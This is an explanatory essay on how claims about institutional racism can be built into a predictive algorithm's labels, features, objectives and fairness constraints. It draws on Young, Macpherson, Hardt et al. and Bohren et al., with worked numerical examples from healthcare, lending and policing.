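# How to represent institutional racism in an algorithm's objectives

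## Institutional racism and the parts of a learning algorithm

Institutional racism is racial disadvantage that results from the normal rules and practices of institutions, whether or not anyone intends it. A learning algorithm is a computer procedure that uses past records to work out how to predict outcomes in new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will fall seriously ill. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts use these predictions to help decide who gets treatment, credit, work or bail. The records come from institutions, so an algorithm that learns from them can carry an old disadvantage into new decisions. It can also pick up a disparity, a measured difference between racial groups, but the calculation doesn't show what caused the difference. Designers who want the algorithm to take account of institutional racism therefore have to supply a claim about causes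 themselves.

### What the term means

The term "institutional racism" goes back to the American civil rights movement. In *Black Power* (1967), the organiser Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton distinguished it from individual racism. Their example of individual racism is the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, by white terrorists, which most of the country condemned. Their example of institutional racism is the death of five hundred Black babies each year in the same city, which they attributed to a lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities. This racism could not be filmed as it happened, because it came from "the operation of established and respected forces in the society", and it drew far less condemnation.

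The two men still gave intent a role in racism. They defined racism as basing decisions on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group", and they thought that its institutional form relies on anti-Black attitudes throughout society. But they no longer required a guilty person to be found behind each harm.

Britain took up the term three decades later, after a public inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Macpherson (1999), in *The Stephen Lawrence Inquiry*, defined institutional racism as a collective failure by an organisation to serve people properly and professionally because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. The failure shows in processes, attitudes and behaviour that discriminate through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping". The word "unwitting" means that people can fail in this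 way without knowing it. Macpherson did not want the definition "cast in stone", as Quartz's *A brief history of institutional racism in the UK and US* recounts. He quoted Carmichael and Hamilton to support the view that the term covers more than openly racist policy.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the fullest account of how harm can arise without a culprit. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building to turn it into condominiums. Flats near her job are few and expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She puts her savings into a car so she can live further out, finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, and then learns that the landlord wants a deposit of three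 months' rent. She no longer has the money and faces homelessness.

Nobody in the story breaks a rule or wishes Sandy harm, and one letting agent even goes out of his way to help. Her trouble comes from the ordinary conduct of lenders, brokers, developers, planners, home buyers and other renters, most of whom could never trace their own share in it. Young calls this a structural injustice. By "structure" she means the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people find already in place when they act. Structures last because people reproduce them. For example, many families believe that suburbs are safer and more comfortable, so they move there. Better schools and shops follow them, and the city districts they left lose people and money until the belief comes true. Past decisions also leave behind physical things, such as highways and rail lines, that limit people's later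 choices.

Sandy is white, so Young's account becomes an account of racism only if we add that members of one racial group are in Sandy's position more often than members of other groups, and that past or present practices put them there. Structural discrimination is disadvantage that builds up in this way across several institutions or over time, so that no single decision accounts for it.

The accounts differ in emphasis, but a model of institutional racism would have to capture four features that run through them:

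- The harm does not depend on anyone's intending it. Young and Macpherson both hold this, and Ture and Hamilton hold a weaker version. A search for prejudiced decision-makers will therefore miss much of it.
- Ordinary rules do the damage. The landlord's deposit rule is the same for every applicant, and its effect depends on what each applicant has saved.
- Several institutions contribute. Macpherson's definition concerns one organisation at a time, while the other two accounts spread the causes over housing, medicine, finance and government. The records of a single hospital will show only the last link of such a chain.
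- The disadvantage persists. Ture and Hamilton observed that established structures tend to perpetuate themselves, and Young explains how: the outcomes of one round of decisions become the starting conditions of the next.

### The dispute over the term

Critics object that people apply the term to any racial gap without showing how an institution produced it. The best-known official statement of this view comes from the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities (2021), which the British government set up after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. The Commission thought that using the term loosely makes real racism look less serious, draws attention away from other causes, and discourages people from minorities by telling them that society is against them. It wanted anyone who accuses an institution to show that the institution treated an ethnic group differently because of its ethnic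 identity. In the *Foreword, introduction, and full recommendations* (2021), the Commission's chair wrote that very few of the remaining impediments and disparities are directly related to racism.

The Commission kept Macpherson's definition, including the word "unwitting", and said it had stood the test of time, so its position is less strict than a demand for proof of malice. One of its examples is a workplace where most people hold no prejudice but discriminate because they think their colleagues expect it, which a survey could reveal. However, it recommended weighing the perpetrator's intent alongside the victim's perception when judging whether something is racist. It also proposed five categories: explained disparities, unexplained disparities, institutional racism within one organisation, systemic racism across connected organisations or society, and structural racism as the legacy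 of past discrimination.

Black and South Asian people in Britain died of COVID-19 at higher rates. The Commission attributed this mainly to greater exposure, because these groups more often lived in dense, deprived urban areas, worked in healthcare or transport, and shared a home with older relatives. It classes a gap that geography and class account for as an explained disparity. Someone who follows Young would ask which rules and past decisions led those groups to those districts and jobs. The Commission's answer was that if systemic racism damaged people's health throughout their lives, overall mortality should show it, yet Black and Asian groups had lower death rates from all causes combined. That is good evidence against the idea that racism worsens every health outcome, but weak evidence about any particular hospital or housing office, because a low overall death rate can coexist with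 an unfair rule in one place.

Several bodies rejected the Commission's conclusions. The BMA (2021), the British doctors' association, complained that the Commission never connected its definitions to its evidence and left out examples of structural racism that the association had submitted. The Centre on the Dynamics of Ethnicity, in its *Response to the government's commission on race and ethnic disparities report 2021* (2021), accused the Commission of overlooking long-standing research on structural and institutional racism.

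These complaints rest on Young's argument that people usually assign responsibility by connecting a harm to an agent who caused it, and that when they find no such agent, they treat the harm as misfortune and stop looking. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, an older essay reprinted in 2014, Young (2014) maintains that well-meaning people who follow accepted rules do most of the damage. If so, a test of intent will miss most of it. British equality law already reflects part of this point. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, give the example of a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, a rule that looks neutral but excludes fluent applicants of other nationalities. An intermediate position is that a structural injustice might still rest on wrongful conduct by individuals who bear no one any ill will, since, as Estlund (2020) points out, the absence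 of hostility does not prove the absence of wrongdoing.

A designer has to meet half of the Commission's demand, because only a specific claim can go into a formula, not the term "institutional racism" itself. One such claim is that clinics in one district referred Black patients to specialists less often than white patients with the same symptoms. This claim names a mechanism, and evidence can count against it. The other half of the demand is that the mechanism must be different treatment because of ethnicity, which would exclude the landlord's deposit and every rule like it.

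### How a predictive model works

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with long-term illnesses and 300 places in an extra-care programme that offers home visits and quicker appointments. It wants to give the places to the patients who need them most, so it builds a model to find those patients.

The hospital starts with the records of earlier patients. Each record contains features, the measured facts the model uses to make its prediction (age, diagnoses, medicines, and visits in the past year). It also contains a label, the recorded outcome the model should predict. Here the label Y is 1 if the patient had an unplanned admission in the following twelve months and 0 if not. The hospital cares about need for care, which no record contains. Need is the construct, and admission is a proxy for it, meaning a measured variable that stands in for another.

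The model is a formula f with adjustable numbers in it, which turns a patient's features x into a score S between 0 and 1. Training means adjusting those numbers until some quantity, the objective, is as small or as large as possible. A common objective is the average error over the n earlier patients:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss is a penalty that grows as the score for patient i moves further from that patient's actual outcome. A designer can add a constraint, which is a condition the output must satisfy even if doing so worsens the objective. Scores become decisions through a decision threshold t. Patients who score at least t get extra care (D = 1), and the rest do not (D = 0). The hospital sets t so that 300 patients qualify.

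Three conditions often come up when people ask whether such a system is fair. In the formulas, A is the patient's racial group, P is a proportion, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

Demographic parity requires that the groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The equal opportunity constraint requires that people with a positive label be selected at equal rates in each group:

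P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Calibration requires that, in each group, the share of people with a positive label among those with a given score equal that score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s

An invented example shows how these diverge. Suppose the hospital has 500 white and 500 Black patients, and the model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1. Of the 200 white patients with the high score, 120 will later have an unplanned admission, as will 30 of the 300 with the low score. Of the 100 Black patients with the high score, 60 will have one, as will 40 of the 400 with the low score. The scores are calibrated in both groups. The table gives the results of three ways of filling the 300 places, drawing lots when only some patients with the same score can have a place.

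| Rule for filling the places | White patients selected | Black patients selected | Later admissions reached, white | Later admissions reached, Black | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 200 | 100 | 120 of 150 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 |
| Equal opportunity constraint | 160 | 140 | 96 of 150 (64%) | 64 of 100 (64%) | 160 |
| Demographic parity | 150 | 150 | 90 of 150 (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 155 |

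Under either constraint, the hospital does worse by its own measure, because it passes over some high-scoring white patients for lower-scoring Black patients. The conflict arises because the base rate, the share of people with a positive label, is 30% in one group and 20% in the other.

Many American states and localities use a tool called COMPAS to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Algorithmic Fairness*). Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfectly accurate tool can give scores the same meaning in both groups and also equalise the rates of false alarms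 and missed cases.

Philosophers disagree about which condition matters. Brian Hedden defends calibration because he thinks a given score should be the same evidence about anyone who receives it. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. They add that when past injustice explains the lower accuracy, anyone who uses the model reinforces that injustice.

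None of the three formulas shows whether the base rates are correct or, if they are, what produced them. Suppose that the two groups of patients are equally ill, but 50 Black patients who needed a hospital bed never got one because the hospital in their district had closed. Their records show no admission, so their label is 0. If all 50 had the low score, then 90 of the 400 low-scoring Black patients (22.5%) were in real need, compared with 10% of the low-scoring white patients. The scores are still perfectly calibrated to the label. If the Black patients really were healthier, the recorded numbers and every entry in the table would be the same. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) traces this limitation to the origin of such criteria in theories of fair distribution. These criteria compare what each group gets from one decision, so they don't account for the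 hospital closure.

### Where a claim about institutions can enter

Leslie and colleagues warn that historical discrimination can enter a system at any stage, from the choice of problem to deployment. Designers can deliberately add a claim about institutions at the same stages. The earliest is the choice of baseline. Before anyone measures discrimination, somebody has to decide which patients count as equally in need, and economists' division of discrimination into direct, systemic and total depends on that decision. Next, the hospital could choose a label that tracks illness more closely than admission does. Its features could include race or a social determinant, which is a measurable condition of a place or institution, such as the distance to the nearest open hospital. It could also add an error model, an explicit statement of how the records differ from the truth. In the case of the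 closed hospital, this would be an estimate of how much admissions in one district understate need.

The objective can also express a claim, if the hospital penalises missing a patient more heavily when earlier neglect made the illness worse. A constraint that reserves places for such patients can do the same. The threshold follows from an administrator's decision to fund 300 places. Decisions about who gets extra care then alter the next set of records. Patients who get extra care this year may well have fewer admissions next year, and a new model trained on those admissions would score them as healthier than they would be without the care.

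## Why data alone do not reveal structural discrimination

An algorithm can find a disparity in its records, but it cannot classify the disparity as structural without an assumption or a measurement from outside those records. Suppose a health service has records on 1,000 people in each of two groups, a and b, and lists 300 people in group a and 180 in group b as needing care. The records could be accurate, and group b healthier. Or perhaps 300 people in each group need care, but the records miss 40% of those in group b, just as some patients' need went unrecorded when their hospital closed. Since 60% of 300 is 180, both explanations fit the records.

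They also lead to the same model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state the standard result: if the penalty is the squared difference between score and label, the best score for people with given features is the average of their labels. A model that knows only each person's group would therefore give scores of 0.30 and 0.18. Now suppose that 30% of group b really do need care, and someone changes their score to 0.30. The average penalty for group b goes up:

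score 0.18: 0.18 × (1 − 0.18)² + 0.82 × 0.18² ≈ 0.148

score 0.30: 0.18 × (1 − 0.30)² + 0.82 × 0.30² = 0.162

Training would move the score away from the truth. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because with a million people the model would only estimate 0.18 more precisely. More features wouldn't reveal unrecorded need either, because every entry in the data would be the same if any 120 of the 820 people in group b with no recorded need had needed care.

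The difficulty is that one known number is the product of two unknown ones:

recorded rate = true rate × recording rate

0.18 = 0.18 × 1 = 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.36 × 0.5

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, point out that diagnosis records alone identify neither how common a condition is nor how often doctors diagnose it when it is present, because multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the observed diagnosis rate unchanged. Doctors diagnose only about a quarter of intimate partner violence cases, by one estimate, and the share varies between racial groups. The paper's method for comparing groups despite this needs further assumptions, including that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition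 whatever their group.

Even accurate records would not show why the groups differ. Suppose group a really is sicker, because an old zoning rule pushed its members into damp housing. Then group a is the one with the structural disadvantage, and the counts of 300 and 180 fit this history just as well.

Data can still rule out some histories. If everyone agrees that clinics miss at most one case in five, then at most 225 people in group b need care, and the groups cannot be equally ill. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives a condition that a dataset must meet if biased labels have distorted a population in which the groups were equal. One of its example datasets probably fails the condition and another could pass. So data can partly test assumptions about bias, but usually more than one assumption fits. The limit of one case in five also had to come from outside the records.

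### Two causal stories with the same statistics

The health example concerns faulty labels, but Hardt and his co-authors showed that the problem remains when the labels are correct. Demographic parity, the equal opportunity constraint and calibration depend only on each person's outcome, group, and score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they do not depend on what the features mean. Their stricter test, equalised odds, requires scores to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same label.

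They constructed two scenarios, which are easiest to follow using a lender as the example. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay and −1 if not. Let A be 1 or −1 depending on the applicant's group, with half the applicants in each.

In the profiling scenario, the lender knows what languages an applicant speaks at home (X₁), which reveals the group exactly, and the applicant's financial activity (X₂):

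X₁ = A

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay))

X₂ = Y + noise

The noise follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the second equation, about 88% of group 1 and about 12% of group −1 would repay. Financial activity (X₂) is related to group only through repayment, so a score that uses X₂ alone satisfies equalised odds. But the most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂, under which applicants gain or lose points for the languages they speak at home.

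In the wealth scenario, group affects wealth (X₃), and the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone:

X₃, given A = a, is normal around a + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), and otherwise normal around a − 1

P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2xy))

Here the most accurate score is R* = X₃, which does not use group membership but still fails equalised odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to use X₃ − A, which lowers one group's scores and raises the other's. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

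The statistics of the two scenarios match exactly, as two steps show. In the profiling scenario R* equals A + Y + noise. Within group a, Y is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), so R* is centred on a + 1 with that probability and on a − 1 otherwise, which is how wealth is distributed in the other scenario. Then, by Bayes' rule, the probability of Y = y for someone in group a with financial activity x₂ is proportional to

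exp(ay) × exp(x₂y) = exp(y(a + x₂)) = exp(yR*)

Scaling the probabilities of repaying and not repaying so that they add up to 1 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2yR*)), which is the repayment rule of the wealth scenario. Group, outcome, the accurate score and the corrected score therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios.

Two applicants, one from each group, both score 0.5 and so have a 73% chance of repaying. In the profiling scenario, the applicant from group 1 reached that score with financial activity of −0.5, while the applicant from group −1 needed 1.5. In the wealth scenario, both have a wealth of 0.5. Many people would object to the first lender but not the second, yet no test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores can distinguish them. Seeing the features hardly helps, because a dataset with all three, in which X₃ = X₁ + X₂, is consistent with both causal explanations until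 someone says what the columns mean.

Hardt and colleagues chose their equations so that the scenarios would produce the same statistics, and many other causal explanations do produce different ones. But a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), shows that the difficulty is general. For almost all systems of equations in which each variable depends on its causes, observations do not determine what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened in other circumstances. Claims about structural discrimination often concern such questions, for example how many people would have received treatment if their hospital had stayed open.

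### What you see is what you get, or we're all equal

Designers who cannot settle the matter from the data have to assume something, and *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) identifies the usual assumptions. The paper describes a decision using three spaces, each with a measure of how far apart any two people or outcomes are. For a college, the construct space contains the traits it cares about, such as an applicant's determination, and nobody can observe this space directly. The observed space contains measurements, such as answers to a survey about determination. The decision space contains the results, such as offers of a place.

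Measurement can change the distances between people. Friedler and colleagues compare the change between groups with the change inside them:

group skew = distortion between groups / distortion within groups

They define structural bias as a skew from construct space to observed space that exceeds a chosen limit. If 300 people in each of the health service's groups need care, the groups have the same rate of need, but their recorded rates differ by 12 percentage points. The service can't calculate the skew without already knowing the true rates. The term is also narrower than structural discrimination. If damp housing has made group a ill and the clinics record this accurately, there is no structural bias in this sense.

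"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the distance between any two people is almost the same in the observed space as in the construct space. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have almost the same distribution of traits in the construct space. The second phrase can also express a policy with the same mathematics, in which a college should treat the groups as equal even though they differ, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the local school. This policy makes more sense for college places than for medical care, because people made ill by damp housing need treatment whatever the cause of their illness.

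Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, a rule that gives similar scores to people with similar records also gives similar scores to people with similar true traits. This guarantee fails for yes-or-no decisions, because any cutoff separates some people who are nearly alike. Under the "we're all equal" assumption, a rule that gives the groups similar decisions overall, for example by satisfying demographic parity, keeps group skew between true traits and final decisions low, however inaccurate the measurements are.

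Suppose the health service has 480 places and considers two rules, one to match each assumption. The first rule treats everyone with a recorded need. The second gives each group 240 places. In group a, the service would draw lots among the 300 recorded cases. In group b, it would treat all 180 recorded cases and draw lots among the other 820 people for the remaining 60 places. The table shows how many people in need each rule would reach.

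| Rule | If the records are accurate | If 300 people in each group need care |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone with a recorded need | a: 300 of 300; b: 180 of 180 | a: 300 of 300; b: 180 of 300 |
| Give each group 240 places | a: 240 of 300; b: 180 of 180, with 60 places going to people who don't need them | a: 240 of 300; b: about 189 of 300 |

Each rule does harm when its assumption is false. The bottom right entry shows that problems remain even when designers correctly assume equality. Equal numbers of places satisfy the guarantee about groups, but the service still doesn't know which people in group b it has overlooked, so it finds only about nine of them with the extra places.

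Structural bias can also exaggerate a real difference, in which case the truth lies between the assumptions. If 240 people in group b need care and clinics record 75% of them, the records again list 180.

### Why removing race from the inputs does not help

A common precaution is to delete race from the features. Hardt and colleagues consider this ineffective because other features can encode race. Suppose that 900 members of group a and 100 of group b live in the north of the city, with the numbers reversed in the south. A model given only people's location scores them 0.288 in the north and 0.192 in the south. The average score is then about 0.278 for group a and 0.202 for group b, so nearly two thirds of the original gap remains. If the gap exists only because clinics miss need in group b, the model also underrates the 100 members of group a who live in the south.

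Deleting location as well may not be enough, because other features can also stand in for race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to race, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that are linked to it together. A person's shop, phone and working hours might each reveal little about race but reveal a lot when combined. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, almost every input correlates with race in some way, and a model may rely more on correlated variables once race is missing. Developers who remove postal codes often keep other variables that correlate with race just as strongly, and they seldom explain why. The article concludes that no technical test can decide which correlations are acceptable, because that is a political choice.

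Deleting features that reveal race can also make decisions worse. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who warn that these features are often relevant to the decision. For example, an illness that is more common in one racial group can indicate a patient's race, but it is also a reason for treatment.

Removing every trace of race from the features would not correct the labels. The model would give everyone in the city a score of 0.24, but the 120 people whose need went unrecorded would still have a label of 0. Evidence from lending also suggests that ignoring race doesn't produce equal treatment of equally reliable people. Hardt and colleagues applied a single cutoff to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that, among borrowers who would not have defaulted, Black borrowers were much less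 likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers.

An institution that never records race makes its disparities harder to find. Its auditors have to estimate each person's race from other information, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that errors in those estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones.

### Whether audits, causal discovery or language models avoid the problem

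Auditors can find structural bias, but usually by adding information that the original data lacked. One study, for example, exposed bias in an American algorithm for predicting health costs by comparing its scores with separate measures of patients' illness.

Policing shows what can happen without such an addition. Suppose officers watch 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people. They stop 100 of the white people and use force against 20, and stop 200 of the Black people and use force against 30. Police records cover only the stops, so officers appear to treat Black people more gently, using force in 15% of stops compared with 20% for white people. But among everyone the officers watched, they used force against 3% of Black people and 2% of white people. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) proves that if police discriminate in choosing whom to investigate,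 many measures of bias cannot be identified from police records without strong, untestable assumptions. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) explains that a second source of data can supply some of the missing information.

An audit that has no second source may still depend on an extra measurement and a model. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) measured how readily residents of New York and Chicago report problems such as fallen trees, without an independent list of the problems. Its extra measurement was duplicate reports. After one resident reports a tree, the city knows that it is there, and the pace of further reports indicates how readily people in that area report problems. Turning the duplicates into a reporting rate takes a model of how people report. The study found large differences between neighbourhoods, which followed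 socioeconomic lines. A hospital has no equivalent of these duplicate reports for patients who never arrive.

Without an outside check on its labels, an audit can show a disparity shrinking when it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on face photographs in which researchers deliberately corrupted one subgroup's labels. As they raised the corruption from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between subgroups appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but it grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones. Where clean labels don't exist, auditors can at least repeat the analysis under a range of assumptions about label bias. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) did this for tools that predict reoffending but learn from arrests,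 and found that even a small bias in who gets arrested could cast doubt on an audit's conclusions.

Causal discovery algorithms take a dataset and propose a diagram of which variables cause which. They typically start from patterns of correlation and need assumptions to get from correlations to causes. A common assumption is faithfulness, which says that causal effects never cancel each other out so exactly as to hide a connection. These algorithms could learn little from the health service's data, because the data have no column for real need and the link between group and recorded need is the same in every history.

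People must also decide how to read the diagram. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) used a diagram learned from 65,123 records to study the effect of sex on income. It estimated a direct effect of 0.025 and an effect through marital status of 0.175. Because it counted any effect above 0.05 as discrimination, it reported indirect but not direct discrimination against women. People chose the 0.05 threshold and chose to count the path through marital status as discriminatory. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), a leading framework, has analysts start by drawing a diagram of their causal assumptions.

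The choice of causal diagram can change the conclusion. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 299 heart failure patients using two diagrams, one developed with a medical expert and one proposed by an algorithm. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.88% with the expert's diagram and +3.17% with the algorithm's. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, so they are not reliable evidence about gender and heart failure. The more important difference is that the algorithm's diagram turned every mediator but one into a confounder. A mediator is a step on the path from gender to death, while a confounder is a background factor related to both. In a study of race, the same change would determine whether living in a poor district counts as part of the effect of race or as something to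 adjust for.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can use more than a dataset because they have learned from texts that describe institutional racism at length. If asked to explain the health service's gap, such a model could suggest closed clinics, high fees, distrust of doctors or a younger population. These ideas come from outside the service's records, and choosing between them takes evidence about this particular city. General knowledge can also mislead. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, by having it draw causal diagrams from only the names and descriptions of variables. In 12 of 15 runs, the diagram led to a different verdict from the reference diagram on whether sex affected a cognitive score. The method that drew the most accurate diagrams overall got this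 verdict wrong in all five of its runs. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be relying on knowledge that the dataset does not contain.

A model's knowledge of racism doesn't change what its objective rewards. If engineers train a language model to predict recorded need, the penalty for group b is still lowest at a score of 0.18, however much the model has learned about closed clinics. Models also don't reliably apply such knowledge in their own judgements. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, and all of them rated the same sentence as less professional in African American Vernacular English than in standard American English.

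An AI agent that can search for documents could do better. It could look up when clinics in group b's districts closed and check whether recorded need fell soon afterwards, as a human auditor might. The closure dates would be evidence from outside the records, but the agent would still have to assume that nothing else reduced the need for care at the same time.

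## Choosing the baseline for equal qualification

Before the health service gathers evidence from outside its records, it has to decide what would count as discrimination. Discrimination usually means treating equally qualified people differently, but two people can be equally qualified at one point in their lives and not at another. Two job applicants may have left school with the same ability and differ ten years later because only one of them could get a first job. A designer has to choose when in their lives to compare people, and that choice affects how much discrimination there appears to be and sometimes which group it appears to harm.

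The reference qualification is the trait on which two people must match to count as equally qualified. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) bases its method for measuring discrimination on the choice of this trait.

### One clinic, three verdicts

An October 2024 draft of the article (Bohren, Hull and Imas 2024) introduces the idea with an invented clinic. A nurse records each patient's medical history and has some freedom over the wording. A doctor then reads the file, talks briefly to the patient and decides whether to recommend screening for colorectal cancer. Three economists want to know whether these recommendations discriminate by race.

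- Economist 1 gives white and Black volunteers identical files and an identical script to follow with the doctor. The doctor recommends screening somewhat less often for the white volunteers, so she reports discrimination against white patients.
- Economist 2 gives the volunteers the same history to tell the nurse, and lets the nurse write the file. Now the white volunteers get slightly more recommendations, because nurses describe their histories in more serious language. She reports discrimination against Black patients.
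- Economist 3 tests a sample of real patients for cancer after the doctor has decided, and compares patients with the same result. White patients are much more likely to get a recommendation. Black patients' families had less contact with doctors in the past, so these patients less often know whether a parent or grandparent had cancer, and their files leave it out.

All three economists measured correctly. The doctor seems to know that the nurses' notes understate Black patients' risk, and partly makes up for it by recommending screening more readily for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same file. Economist 1 measures only this adjustment. If the clinic removed it on her advice, Black patients with cancer would miss more screenings than they do now.

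### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Bohren and her co-authors separate the doctor's own actions from what reaches the doctor through the file. Let X be the record the decision-maker sees, A the person's group and Q the reference qualification. The decision rule D(a, x) gives the decision for someone in group a with record x.

Direct discrimination is different treatment by group of people with the same record:

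D(white, x) ≠ D(Black, x)

Total discrimination is the gap between equally qualified people, whatever their records contain:

average decision for white people with Q = q − average decision for Black people with Q = q

Systemic discrimination is the part of that gap that would remain if the decision-maker applied one group's rule to everybody. It arises from traits that other decisions have shaped, such as the wording of the nurse's notes.

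Suppose the nurse gives each patient a risk score of low, medium or high. Economist 2's baseline compares white and Black patients who told the nurse the same history. Among these patients, white patients get a medium or high score with probability 0.6 and a high score with probability 0.3. For Black patients, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. The doctor screens white patients if their score is medium or high, but Black patients only if their score is high. The table gives the share of patients who would be screened under each rule.

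| Rule | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Screen from medium upward | 0.6 (actual) | 0.4 |
| Screen only at high | 0.3 | 0.2 (actual) |

The total gap is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the doctor applied the white patients' rule to everyone, a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 would remain, and this is the systemic part. The other 0.2 is direct discrimination, since it comes from the stricter rule for Black patients.

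The split depends on which rule we apply to everyone. Under the Black patients' rule, the systemic part is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the direct part is 0.3. Bohren and colleagues allow either version or the average of the two, which here gives a systemic part of 0.15 and a direct part of 0.25. The total is 0.4 in every case, so it is safer to report than the systemic part alone.

Unequal records also do harm only when they change a decision. If Black and white patients had the same 0.6 chance of a medium or high score, but Black patients were less likely to score high, a doctor who screened everyone with a medium or high score would screen both groups at the same rate. A doctor who screened only patients with high scores would screen a smaller share of Black patients than of white patients.

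A predictive model that is not given patients' race applies the same rule to everyone, so it cannot discriminate directly in the economists' sense. If such a model replaced the doctor and recommended screening for patients at medium risk or above, the gap would halve to 0.2. Its makers could truthfully report no direct discrimination, and an audit that compared only patients with the same risk score would find nothing wrong.

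### Where the baseline can go

An earlier baseline brings more decisions into the measurement. The table sets out four positions and the test each implies for an algorithm.

| Reference qualification | What counts as discrimination | Test for an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The record the decision-maker sees | Different decisions for people with the same record | Same features, same score, whatever the person's race |
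| Present productivity or need | Different selection rates among people who could do the job equally well, or are equally ill | Equalised odds, if the labels are accurate |
| Ability on entering the labour market | Different selection rates among people who started with the same ability | Equal selection rates among people with the same early measure, such as a school test |
| None, because everyone counts as equal at birth | Any difference in selection rates | Demographic parity |

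Most economic research on discrimination has used the baseline in the top row, usually implicitly. The bottom row amounts to assuming "we're all equal". The middle rows differ in how they treat skills that a person never had the chance to acquire.

Bohren and colleagues call a gap informational when equally productive people send different signals. For example, membership of an exclusive club may bring a worker to an employer's notice without making the worker any better at the job. They call a gap technological when earlier discrimination has changed productivity, as when someone is less skilled because a firm denied them training. Anyone who uses present productivity as the baseline counts only the informational gap as discrimination, while a baseline from before the training was denied counts both.

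Some informational gaps are easier to remove than others. If police have charged Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a judge who knows this can give a Black defendant's criminal record less weight. This kind of adjustment does not help when the evidence is less informative for one group. For instance, if an employer uses a test that was designed for men and predicts women's performance poorly, the employer needs better information about the women.

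The choice of baseline also determines whether pay gaps that result from people's own decisions count as discrimination. Some women avoid asking for a raise or take a job with flexible hours, perhaps because of how others have taught them to behave. If the baseline is set before they learned this behavior, the resulting pay gap counts as systemic discrimination, but a study that matches men and women on these preferences leaves that gap out.

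### Measuring the systemic part with an iterated audit

Economists usually measure direct discrimination in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex. This method cannot detect discrimination that has already shaped real applicants' résumés, because the researchers write the résumés themselves.

An iterated audit covers at least two decisions in a row. It measures direct discrimination at each decision, how the earlier outcome changes a person's record at the later decision, and how the later decision-maker responds to that record. Adding up the direct discrimination at each stage isn't enough, because a small bias in awarding internships can have a large effect on hiring if employers hire only former interns, and no effect if they ignore internships.

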